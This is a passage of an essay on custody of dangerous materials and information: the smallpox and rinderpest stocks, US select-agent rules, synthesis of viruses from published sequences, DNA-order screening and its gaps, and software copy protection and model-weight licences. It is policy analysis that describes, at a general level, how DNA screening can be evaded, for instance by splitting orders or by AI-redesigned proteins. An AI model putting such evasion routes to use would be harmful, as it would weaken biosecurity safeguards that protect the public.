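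The United States had pressed for the programme because it suspected that other countries kept undeclared stocks of smallpox virus. A defector had described a secret Soviet smallpox weapon. People who wanted to keep the known stocks argued that destroying them would not eliminate hidden ones, and that researchers needed live virus to develop drugs and safer vaccines against an attack.

Those who favoured destruction replied that the two laboratories were themselves a risk, since an accident or a dishonest employee could release the virus. They also wanted a simple rule that nobody may possess smallpox virus, so that governments could treat any possession as a crime against humanity. That rule is harder to defend while two countries have an exemption.

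Tucker thought each side in the debate over destroying the smallpox stocks was right about the risks it emphasised. He also doubted that anyone could verify their destruction. Even if both governments destroyed all their known samples, nobody could prove that none had been removed earlier. WHO holds inventories, which listed 451 samples in Atlanta and 691 in Russia in 2009. But the virus multiplies whenever scientists work with it, so a correct count of vials does not rule out an extra one. WHO also depends on the two governments' cooperation. In 1994 Russia moved its stock from Moscow to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, without asking WHO first.

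The research has produced treatments for smallpox. WHO reported in 2025 that regulators had approved two drugs, tecovirimat in the United States in 2018 and NIOCH-14 in Russia in 2022. The programme has since gained a new purpose because of mpox, a related disease with 124,753 confirmed cases in 128 countries from 2022 to 2024. Some of the vaccines and drugs developed against smallpox are also approved for mpox. In 1995, a panel of American government advisers expected the essential research to take three to five years, but the programme is now in its 28th year. The reasons for keeping the virus have changed as earlier goals were met, so it is hard to say what would complete the research.

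In 2024 the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans its next review for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, still calls for destruction. The debate has also changed because laboratories may now be able to rebuild the virus from its published sequence. The Assembly considered this possibility in 2016, according to WHO (2019).

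WHO is supposed to inspect both laboratories every two years. WHO (2026) reports that its inspectors visited Vector in November 2025 and Atlanta in April and May 2026, and that they found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction. The schedule has slipped at times. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* page lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023.

### Rinderpest and the problem of vaccine

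Rinderpest, a cattle disease that could kill nearly every animal in a herd, is the only other disease that people have eradicated. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) declared the world free of it in 2011, then set out to reduce the number of laboratories that held the virus, as WHO had done with smallpox.

| Virus | Date | Laboratories known to have it |
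|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 1975 | 75 |
| | End of 1977 | 18 |
| | End of 1979 | 7 |
| | End of 1983 | 2 |
| Rinderpest | 2011 | 44 |
| | 2021 | 14 |
| | April 2024 | 12 |

The figures for 2011 and 2021 come from *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022). According to FAO (2024), the 12 laboratories in 2024 were seven that the two organisations had designated to hold the virus and five others in five different countries. WOAH (2024) planned to use its expert committee's opinions to persuade those five countries.

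The number of rinderpest virus holders is unlikely to fall to two soon, partly because of the vaccine. Rinderpest vaccine contains a weakened form of rinderpest virus, whereas smallpox vaccine contains a different, milder virus. A country could therefore give up smallpox virus and still protect its people. Researchers had hoped the vaccine for a related disease of sheep and goats might replace rinderpest vaccine, but it did not protect cattle. FAO and WOAH therefore decided to maintain and even expand emergency stocks of rinderpest vaccine, so some laboratories have to keep the virus in some form.

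The two organisations have written stricter terms for these laboratories than WHO ever had for the 75 holders of smallpox. Under a draft resolution, WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), each designated laboratory has to:

- keep an inventory that records everything entering and leaving, and share it with both organisations
- get their approval before it works with the virus or ships any
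- pay for regular inspections and audits of its stock
- keep reducing what it holds, until only vaccine and the material to make it remain.

The draft names eight laboratories in seven countries, and WOAH (2026) lists a resolution with the same title as final. The draft says that samples of the virus from natural outbreaks should be destroyed. No such instruction applies to the two smallpox stocks, which consist largely of samples from outbreaks.

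The Pirbright Institute in England has gone furthest in destroying its stocks of rinderpest virus. It held most of the world's laboratory samples, according to BBC News' *Largest world stock of animal-killing virus destroyed by UK lab*. Its scientists sequenced the full genome of each distinct sample, including 51 viruses from natural outbreaks, and then destroyed more than 3,000 samples, finishing in June 2019. The institute's *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019) quotes its rinderpest expert Michael Baron, who thought the disease was most likely to return through an escape from a laboratory. He hoped other laboratories would also destroy their samples.

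Sequencing rinderpest viruses before destroying them made destruction easier to accept, because scientists kept the information they might want later. It also weakens the claim that the virus is gone. *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* says one reason for the sequencing was to be able to recover the viruses "if ever required", and laboratories in the wider programme were expected to put their sequences in public databases.

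Several directors whom Budke and colleagues interviewed in 2021 did not know exactly what rinderpest material their institutes had. Two of the six institutes without official approval had no plans to destroy or transfer theirs. Even at an approved laboratory, staff analysing samples of the sheep and goat virus unexpectedly found rinderpest in one of them. The contamination had probably happened in the late 1990s, when the laboratory was working with both viruses, so for about twenty years it had held rinderpest virus that was listed in its inventory as something else. Staff destroyed the contaminated material and, according to their records, had never sent any of it elsewhere.

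### Select agents: custody for working laboratories

The American select agent programme covers pathogens that hundreds of laboratories have good reasons to keep. It aims to identify those laboratories and control what they do, but not to reduce their number to a handful.

The programme began in response to a mail order for plague bacteria. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order, because private possession of plague bacteria was not a crime. In 1996 Congress passed a law in response that required laboratories to register before they sent or received listed pathogens. Laboratories that already held stocks did not have to register if they never transferred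 any.

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, and five people died. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then extended the registration requirement to everyone who possessed or used a listed pathogen. The CDC runs the system for human diseases and the Department of Agriculture for animal and plant diseases.

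A laboratory first applies to register, naming the pathogens, the rooms, the intended work and an official who answers for compliance. The FBI then checks everyone who will have access. A serious criminal conviction, for instance, rules a person out. The registered laboratory must keep an inventory of its stored pathogens and a record of who has had access to them. The sender and recipient must apply for government approval before any transfer, and the recipient confirms when the package arrives. A supplier therefore no longer has to judge for itself whether a customer is genuine, which was the weakness Harris exploited. Government inspectors visit before approving a laboratory and at intervals afterwards, sometimes without notice. If a pathogen is stolen, lost or released, the laboratory must report it immediately.

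Several of these rules address weaknesses that Shooter found in Birmingham. British approval was voluntary, the people doing the work changed without notice, and strains moved between laboratories without the committee's knowledge. Under the American rules, unapproved work, unreported staff changes and unreported transfers all violate federal law. The rules are weaker against a vetted employee who takes a trace of a pathogen and grows more elsewhere, because no vial would be missing.

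### Live anthrax with the wrong label

The rules also depend on laboratories knowing what is in their vials. Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, produced anthrax spores, irradiated them to kill them, and supplied them to laboratories developing detectors and other defences. Dead spores are not a select agent, so the recipients did not have to register and nobody had to approve the shipments. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found live anthrax bacteria in one of these samples.

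In its review that July, the Defense Department counted 86 laboratories, some abroad, that had received live spores from Dugway over about a decade. More than half of the supposedly dead batches still stored at Dugway contained live spores. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

Dugway had tested its batches, but only by checking whether anything grew from a small portion of each. If k live spores remain in a well-mixed batch and the test uses a fraction f of it, the chance of missing all of them is

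(1 − f)^k

For example, if ten spores survive and the test uses a twentieth of the batch, it will miss them about 60% of the time. A negative result is good evidence that a batch does not contain many live spores, but poor evidence that it contains none. The rules needed assurance that there were none, because the bacterium can multiply from a few survivors.

A single faulty procedure at Dugway created undeclared copies of the pathogen in dozens of laboratories, whereas an ordinary inventory error might misplace one vial. More inspections of registered laboratories would not have found the copies, because the paperwork was in order. A recipient discovered the problem by testing the material again instead of trusting the label.

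### What the rules cost research

In 2010, Dias and colleagues tried to measure how the laws of 2001 and 2002 had affected American research on anthrax and Ebola. They counted papers, authors and collaborations before and after. The field produced more papers each year and attracted more new researchers after the laws, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding as before.

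Not all of that can be attributed to the rules. Federal funding for biodefence rose enormously after the anthrax letters, and a sudden increase in funding usually produces less per dollar, especially while laboratories are hiring and building. Papers also appear years after the grants that paid for them. The study is therefore weaker evidence of what compliance cost than of the rules' failure to drive researchers out of the field.

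Smallpox research was restricted much more tightly. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine called the shortage of laboratories that could work with live virus "a serious constraint" on the research it was recommending. But the restriction affected few scientists, because few people outside the two centres had much use for the virus.

### Why custody suits smallpox better than anthrax

Smallpox virus infected only people. The official history of its eradication attributes reports of the virus in monkeys and rodents to contaminated laboratory samples. Once people stopped catching the disease, no new copies appeared in nature, so a list of the laboratories holding the virus could in principle account for every copy in the world.

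Anthrax bacteria form spores that can survive in soil for decades, and they still kill livestock in many countries, including the United States, so a register of laboratories cannot cover every source. Hospital laboratories also find new copies of select agents in patients' samples during routine work, and must report them, then destroy them or transfer them to a registered laboratory. Controlling laboratory stocks can still keep people from getting well-studied strains that are ready to use, and anyone starting from soil would need more skill and time.

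The difference also affects how easy a failure is to notice. A single case of smallpox anywhere would prove that someone had kept or made the virus, although it might already be spreading by then. A case of anthrax usually has a natural cause, such as contact with an infected animal, so investigators have to work out whether a laboratory was involved.

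## What is custody worth when a pathogen can be rebuilt from its sequence?

A virus's genome is a sequence of chemical letters that scientists can store as text. They publish these sequences because other researchers need them to design vaccines and diagnostic tests, and companies will make DNA to order from a text file. A sufficiently skilled laboratory can therefore make some viruses without a sample, much as an AI developer can imitate a rival's model without its weights. Inspectors who check inventories would not detect this, because no vial goes missing from any registered stock.

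### Polio, influenza and horsepox

In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially supplied DNA. The project took about three years. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), virologists were not surprised, because researchers had shown two decades earlier that cells would produce poliovirus if given DNA copied from it. But those researchers, unlike the Stony Brook team, had started with the virus. Eckard Wimmer, one of the Stony Brook scientists, told the *New York Times* that the work was a warning that terrorists could do the same.

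Three years later, scientists at the CDC and other institutions rebuilt the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Until then, no laboratory had a stock of it. Researchers had worked out its genome from the preserved tissue of people it killed. The US government then made the rebuilt virus a select agent.

The poliovirus genome has about 7,500 letters and the smallpox virus genome about 185,000. For years, specialists thought viruses of the smallpox group were too large and awkward to build. In January 2018, David Evans, Ryan Noyce and a colleague published the synthesis of horsepox, a virus in that group that does not cause significant disease in humans. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, notes that the company Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work with "modest funding" because it wanted a new smallpox vaccine. A headline in *Science*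 put the cost at $100,000.

### What horsepox changed in the smallpox debate

Noyce and Evans (2018) acknowledged in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that a method for assembling horsepox could also assemble smallpox. They wrote that synthetic biology "compromises" the strategy of keeping smallpox virus in two secure laboratories, and that no pathogen can now be permanently eradicated.

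The possibility of rebuilding smallpox supports arguments on both sides of the debate over the last stocks. Destroying them would no longer put the virus beyond everyone's reach, so destruction is less valuable and governments have another reason to keep developing treatments. But if scientists could rebuild the virus in an emergency, there is less need to store it.

How much destroying the stocks would reduce the risk depends on the yearly chance that someone rebuilds the virus and releases it, which nobody knows. Suppose the two laboratories together have a 0.4% chance of an escape each year, as Klotz and Sylvester's estimate for high-containment laboratories would imply. Destroying the stocks would then remove four-fifths of the total risk if the yearly chance of rebuilding and release is 0.1%, but only a sixth if it is 2%.

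Noyce and Evans thought few people could repeat their work. It took advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that are not widely available, and published methods leave out details that experts take for granted. Customers also could not order smallpox DNA by mail. Epstein and colleagues, however, describe the horsepox method as one that many molecular biologists could carry out.

Critics objected to the publication as well as the experiment. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* argues that the paper would help a group determined to make smallpox, because it explained how the team had overcome technical difficulties. It quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on WHO's smallpox advisory committee, who said that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Other virologists saw no major technical advance. Both views can be right, since a paper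 can teach leading virologists little and still help a competent team that would otherwise have got stuck. Koblentz also doubted that the benefits justified the risk. He found the scientific case for a horsepox-based vaccine weak and the business case weaker.

Most people still lack the skill and equipment to build a virus, but that is probably true of fewer people each year. Noyce and Evans pointed out that laboratories could buy assembly kits and machines that print DNA, and that the price of synthetic genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years. Custody of the existing stocks is still useful against anyone who could steal a vial but not build a virus. It does little against an expert team with a good laboratory, such as one a government might run in secret.

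### Checking orders for DNA

Governments can't withdraw the published genomes, but anyone who wants to turn one into a virus still needs DNA. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, so someone can control this complement to the genome.

In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* showed how little control there was by ordering a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome using an invented company name and the address of a London house. He had taken scientists' advice to make sure the fragment was harmless. At the time, many suppliers screened their orders only sometimes or not at all.

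Screening covers both the customer and the DNA. The supplier first confirms who the customer is, checks the name against government lists of prohibited buyers and looks for warning signs, such as an odd delivery address or an order that doesn't fit the person's job. Software then compares the sequence with databases of known organisms. It also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce and compares that too, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, an expert reviews the order. The supplier may ask what the customer wants the DNA for and whether the customer has permission to hold it before filling or refusing the order. American suppliers can report suspicious orders to the FBI.

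Gene synthesis companies began screening orders themselves, partly to forestall badly designed regulation. Five of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, which includes keeping records for eight years. Earlier that year, two large suppliers had proposed a cheaper method that would have checked orders automatically against a continually updated list of dangerous sequences, with no expert review. They withdrew it within months after critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did.

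Synthetic DNA gets cheaper every year but an expert's time does not, so reviewing false alarms from screening takes up a growing share of the price. Newer tools try to reduce this cost. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers free automated screening that compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. This means suppliers don't have to reveal their customers' designs, and nobody can use the database as a catalogue of dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) also provides free screening software.

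### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

In 2006 a US government advisory board recommended common screening standards and a rule that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that follow them. The government adopted that rule 18 years later.

| US policy | Shortest sequence to screen for | Whom it binds | Who checks the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | 200 letters | Nobody | Nobody |
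| 2023 guidance | 50 letters | Nobody | Nobody |
| 2024 framework | 200 letters, then 50 from October 2026 | Federally funded buyers | The supplier itself |
| November 2026 policy | 50 letters | Federally funded buyers | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

The 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA, the form in which companies sell whole genes. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that suppliers widely followed the guidance, although it was voluntary. The 2023 version added RNA, single-stranded DNA and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory.

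The 2024 framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it. The order was also meant to cover research done without federal money, which accounts for about a quarter of American work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and its requirements take full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and send every order of 50 letters or more through screening software that NIST has tested. NIST will also try to get dangerous orders past the suppliers. A new benchtop machine has to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher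 who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the system workable but notes that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. This gap may be smaller in practice, because *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, and a supplier that wants their business may find it simplest to screen everyone. Foreign companies that sell to Americans have the same incentive, and Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that this could spread screening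 abroad without a treaty. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other weaknesses that several scientists described to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt, who works on biosecurity at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried that people could split an order among several suppliers, in pieces too short to trigger screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, or the many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for its new work.

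A person with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier, so the worst supplier matters more than the average one. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for would-be attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers are lax. The American policy partly works against the last target, because the government will publish a list of certified suppliers and anyone can see who is missing.

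### What the law actually forbids

No general US law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching biosecurity law with enforceable penalties apart from the select agent programme. That programme covers the genomes of some viruses as well as the viruses themselves, so a company can be liable for selling such a genome to an unregistered customer even though it isn't required to check what the customer ordered.

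Under a 2004 US law specific to smallpox, anyone who makes the virus without permission faces 25 years to life in prison. Congress defined the virus as anything with at least 85% of its gene sequence, which arguably includes the harmless virus in smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious crime, and the government's advisers recommended repealing the law in 2006. Canada also makes possession of smallpox virus a crime. WHO recommends that no laboratory outside the two official ones hold more than 20% of the smallpox genome as physical DNA, and some countries have stricter limits.

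Bills in both chambers of Congress would make screening compulsory for private customers, and NTI wants them merged and passed early in the new Congress. The European Union is considering a Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, that would require suppliers to screen orders and verify customers. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024.

### Proteins redesigned with AI

Screening software flags sequences that resemble known threats. AI design tools can change much of a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its shape and function, and the result may no longer resemble the original closely enough to be flagged.

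Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. They used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs did not detect the variants reliably, and some did much worse than others. The team reported the weakness to the developers before publishing, and most updated their software. After the updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the original protein.

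The researchers used computers to predict which variants would work and didn't make any of the proteins, so the true share of working variants that escape detection could be higher or lower than 3%. The result applies only to individual proteins, which are much simpler than a virus. Better screening software also makes no difference at a supplier that doesn't screen.

The team kept the redesigned sequences out of the paper and gave them to IBBIS, which decides who may see them. This applies custody to information that only a few people have so far. The same approach could not work for the smallpox genome, which has been public for decades.

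### When export rules get in the way

The *Science* study had authors in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) uses it as an example of international work that American export law can obstruct. The paper's main concern is testing whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an American tester in Washington sends results to a British colleague in California, the law may treat that as an export to Britain. A licence can take a month or more, but AI companies often want to finish testing in weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that companies will leave out foreign experts, test less or break the law. The exclusion for published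 information rarely helps, because test results are confidential. So an openly published genome can be free of export control while a private conversation about what an AI model could do with it needs a licence.

The problem is narrower than this suggests. Commerce Department rules let companies share, without a licence, many kinds of biological information with people from 43 countries, including most American allies. The State Department's rules on biological agents modified for military use have no such allowance, but both departments can issue licences that last several years. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that export law gives companies a reason to test their models, because a developer could break the law if its public model reveals controlled information to foreigners.

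Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a company abandoning a test because of the rules. Their best evidence of a burden is OpenAI's complaint to the White House in October 2025, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, but the remedies Bloomfield and colleagues propose are modest. They ask for clear guidance, faster decisions and an exception for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits.

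## What did software licensing do against unlicensed copies?

People can copy a computer program without a supplier's help, whereas a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse an order. Software companies have depended mainly on copyright, which lets the owner of a program forbid others to copy it. A licence permits copying within agreed limits.

A license to install a program on one machine does not physically stop a customer from installing it on a second. To enforce the limit, the owner has to learn that the extra copy exists, find out who made it, and sue or threaten to. Doing all this is rarely worthwhile for a $60 program on a home computer. Companies therefore built locks into their programs and saved legal action mostly for copiers whom they could find and who could pay.

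### Locks inside the program

The simplest protection is a serial number, which the customer types in during installation and the program tests against a rule. Windows 95 mainly tested whether the last seven digits added up to a multiple of seven, so a serial number of all ones worked. Later rules were harder to guess, but the test was still inside the program, where a skilled copier could study it and write a program to generate valid numbers. Most copiers didn't need to, since one genuine number worked for everyone who had it.

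A dongle is a small device that must be plugged into the computer for a program to run. Vendors of expensive engineering and music software used dongles because copying the files does not copy the device. Users then needed a piece of hardware to run software that otherwise required hardly anything else. Copiers responded by editing the program to skip the check and passing on the edited version. Paying customers still needed the dongle and could not use the program if they lost it.

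Online activation moves part of the test to the vendor's servers. Windows XP, released in 2001, sent Microsoft a code derived from the serial number and the computer's hardware, and Microsoft could refuse a number that was used on too many machines. This made it much harder for friends to share a disc. But Microsoft exempted large business customers, who would have had to activate thousands of machines, and a business serial number leaked before the product went on sale. Copies with that number ran on any computer without activation. Microsoft's first major update, released a year later, would not install on those copies.

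All these locks run on a machine that the copier controls. Only one person has to defeat a lock, because everyone else can then download the unlocked copy.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 added legal penalties for breaking a technical lock on a copyrighted work and for making or selling tools for doing so. Film studios used the ban on tools against DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The law works against people the authorities can find. Gary Bowser, who helped sell devices that let Nintendo consoles run copied games, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2022. The law is weaker against people who use a program after someone else has broken the lock. In 2010, in a case about a company whose technicians had used a program without its dongle check, a federal appeals court held that the law covers breaking a lock but not using the work afterwards, so the vendor had to rely on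 other claims. The law also burdens security researchers, who need exemptions that the government reconsiders every three years.

### What a few weeks of delay are worth

Computer game publishers often pay for copy protection that they know will fail. Denuvo, a commercial product, makes a game's licence checks hard to remove. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, measured what publishers lose when someone "cracks" Denuvo and releases a copy that runs without payment. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that he studied 86 games on Steam, a large online shop. The games came out between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

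Cracking a game's copy protection in the first week after release cost the publisher about 20% of revenue, while cracking it after six weeks cost about 5%. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* says that after twelve weeks, games earned so little that it made practically no difference whether the protection still worked.

Delaying unlicensed copies is valuable for games because most games sell quickly or not at all. If a game's sales fell by 30% every week, for example, it would earn 88% of its lifetime revenue in the first six weeks, so a lock that failed in the seventh week would still have protected most of its sales. Office software keeps its value much longer, so six weeks of protection would be worth far less to its vendor.

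Volckmann had no sales figures and used player and customer review counts instead. The method also relies on cracks appearing at random times, which Volckmann, quoted by TweakTown, called "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If crackers start with the games likely to sell best, the comparison could understate the loss. All 86 games had Denuvo at first, so the study is better evidence about losing protection early than about never having it.

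Copy protection has drawbacks for paying customers. The Rotterdam School of Management's *PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet* refers to research at the school suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks with minimal losses, and might gain sales from people who strongly dislike it.

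### Audits and the piracy estimates

Contracts for business software often let the vendor check how many copies the customer has installed. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, also collected tips from employees, paying some of them, and demanded money from their employers. Ernie Ball, a Californian maker of guitar strings, paid $65,000 to settle a case after a raid in 2000 found unlicensed programs on its computers. The industry probably gained more from the publicity than from the money, although Ernie Ball's owner responded by moving the company to open-source software.

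The association's last worldwide estimates date from 2018. BSA (2018) presented them as a reason for businesses to check their networks, since unlicensed software can carry security threats. TorrentFreak's *PC Software Piracy Decreases Worldwide But Remains Rampant* (2018) reports that 37% of the software on personal computers was unlicensed in 2017, down from 39% two years earlier, and that the unlicensed software had a commercial value of $46.3 billion. The survey covered more than 110 countries and regions and drew nearly 23,000 responses, according to DW's *Unlicensed software a cyberthreat* (2018).

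The association estimated how many programs people had installed, subtracted the number that vendors had licensed, and treated the remainder as unlicensed. Nobody counted the unlicensed copies directly, so an error in the installation estimate has a large effect on the result. Suppose the survey estimates 100 installed programs for every 63 that vendors licensed. If that estimate is 10% too high, the true number is about 91, and the unlicensed share falls from 37% to 31%. An error of that size could easily account for a two-point change between surveys.

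In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office reported that experts also questioned how the association extended its results to countries it had not surveyed, and whether every unlicensed copy replaced a sale, as the association assumed. Many people who copy an expensive program would never have bought it. The association's members benefit from high estimates, which support their case for tougher laws.

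The 2017 rate was almost the same as the 36% that Varian quoted in 2005. That could mean a decade of activation and audits achieved little. But computers had also spread fastest in countries where unlicensed copying was common, which would push up the world average even if the rate was falling in every country.

### Keeping the program on the vendor's servers

With hosted access, the program never reaches the customer's machine, so the vendor doesn't need a lock there and can cut off anyone who stops paying. Much business software now works this way, including online word processors and sales databases.

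Renting out software gives less protection against copying if the program still runs on the customer's computer. In 2013 Adobe began offering new versions of Photoshop only by subscription, with regular online checks, but copiers had a working version within days.

People can still share passwords to a hosted program, or reconstruct it. Players of *World of Warcraft*, an online game, need both a program on their own computers and a server run by the publisher, Blizzard. Enthusiasts wrote substitute server programs, partly by studying the messages between the players' program and Blizzard's server. One group's server, Nostalrius, had about 150,000 active players when legal threats from Blizzard led it to close in 2016. Building a substitute took years of skilled work, far more than the minutes needed to copy an ordinary game.

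Customers who use hosted software lose access to it when they stop paying or the vendor closes the service, and their files are often stored on the vendor's machines. Piracy is only part of the reason vendors moved to hosting. They also like the steady income and having only one copy to update.

### Secrecy agreements and the Unix source code

AT&T tried to protect the source code of its Unix operating system largely by contract. Universities needed the code for research, and AT&T supplied it under strict limits on who could see it. Muffett recalls in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless* that people largely ignored the limits, copied the code privately and gained influence from having it. In the 1970s, John Lions, a lecturer in Australia, wrote a commentary that included the full source code of an early version. AT&T restricted distribution of the commentary, so programmers made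 photocopies from other photocopies until a publisher released it legally in 1996.

AT&T's original code then became less important as programmers rebuilt Unix without it. Programmers at Berkeley gradually replaced AT&T's code in their own version of Unix, and when an AT&T subsidiary sued, the 1994 settlement required Berkeley to remove only three of about 18,000 files. Linus Torvalds had meanwhile started Linux, a separate system that worked like Unix and was free to copy. Muffett dates the end of AT&T's hold to about 1995, when Linux became a credible replacement.

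Muffett concludes that guarding AI model weights is pointless too. The comparison is weak on one point, because AT&T made unusually little effort to guard the Unix code. It gave the code to many universities, whose students and staff changed every year. The contracts also worked better against companies than against programmers. Computer manufacturers that sold their own versions of Unix were easy to identify, and they paid AT&T for licences.

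### Licences that allow copying on conditions

Open-source licences permit copying and attach conditions to it. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux. Anyone may copy, change and sell a GPL program, but whoever passes on a working version must also offer the source code on the same terms. A company that only gives customers access to a program it hosts does not pass on a copy, so the ordinary GPL does not require it to share its changes. A stricter version, the Affero GPL, was written to require sharing in that case too.

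An owner who charges nothing for a program has trouble proving financial loss when someone breaches its licence. The Federal Circuit dealt with this problem in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a free program for controlling model trains, released under an open-source licence. Matthew Katzer's company used parts of it in a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of what it had changed.

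The trial court saw this as a possible breach of contract, but the appeals court saw possible copyright infringement, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met certain terms. Those words made permission depend on the terms, so anyone who ignored them was copying without permission. Treating the case as infringement made it easier to get a court order to stop, because courts in that part of the country presumed that infringement caused irreparable harm. The judges also rejected the argument that Jacobsen had no economic interest in a free program, since free distribution can bring a programmer reputation, users and improvements.

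But the trial court again refused Jacobsen the order in 2009 for lack of evidence of specific harm, and the parties settled in early 2010.

Groups that enforce open-source licences often reach an agreement without suing, according to the law firm Proskauer. When the Free Software Foundation did sue the equipment maker Cisco in 2008, Cisco settled the following year, made a donation and appointed someone to oversee compliance.

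The television maker Vizio has resisted for much longer. Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it ran Linux but came with no source code. Vizio sent some code in January 2019, but according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*, the code lacked files needed to build a working program. The Conservancy sued in October 2021 as a customer, although it had not written the software. If it wins, every buyer of a device that runs GPL software might be able to demand the code, and manufacturers would answer to far more people than a few programmers.

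The judge has not yet settled that question. *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (Software Freedom Conservancy, 2025) reports the judge's provisional view that Vizio made a direct contract when it received a request for the code. *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes two later rulings. In December 2025 the judge held that version 2 of the GPL does not require Vizio to let customers reinstall modified software on their televisions. The Software Freedom Conservancy considers that ruling irrelevant to its claim. In February 2026 the judge left the alleged contract and the rights of customers to be decided at trial because the facts were in dispute.

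Kühn (2026) reports in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* that the court cancelled a January trial date four days beforehand. The next date was in August, and the Conservancy's case page now lists "late 2026". The Conservancy bought the television more than eight years ago and does not yet have a verdict.

### Conditions on released model weights

Some AI developers release weights under licences that forbid certain uses. These conditions only work if they are passed on with the copies. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, bans using them to make pornography and requires anyone who passes on a model, or a modified version, to include the licence.

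Licence terms often get lost on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined two million models on the site and compared the licence on each modified model with the licence on the model it came from. Most changes were from restrictive to permissive licences, even where the original terms seemed to forbid it. According to the study, this suggests that developers are influenced more by pressure to be open than by fear of legal action.

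Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences further, into finished software. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for projects that used any of about 9,000 popular models. They kept the 136,375 projects whose code ran a model and excluded those that only mentioned one. They then compared the two licences in each link and counted a conflict when the later licence was incompatible with the earlier one.

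| Link | Conflicts under Jewitt and colleagues' rules | Under the European Commission's rules | Under an earlier study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
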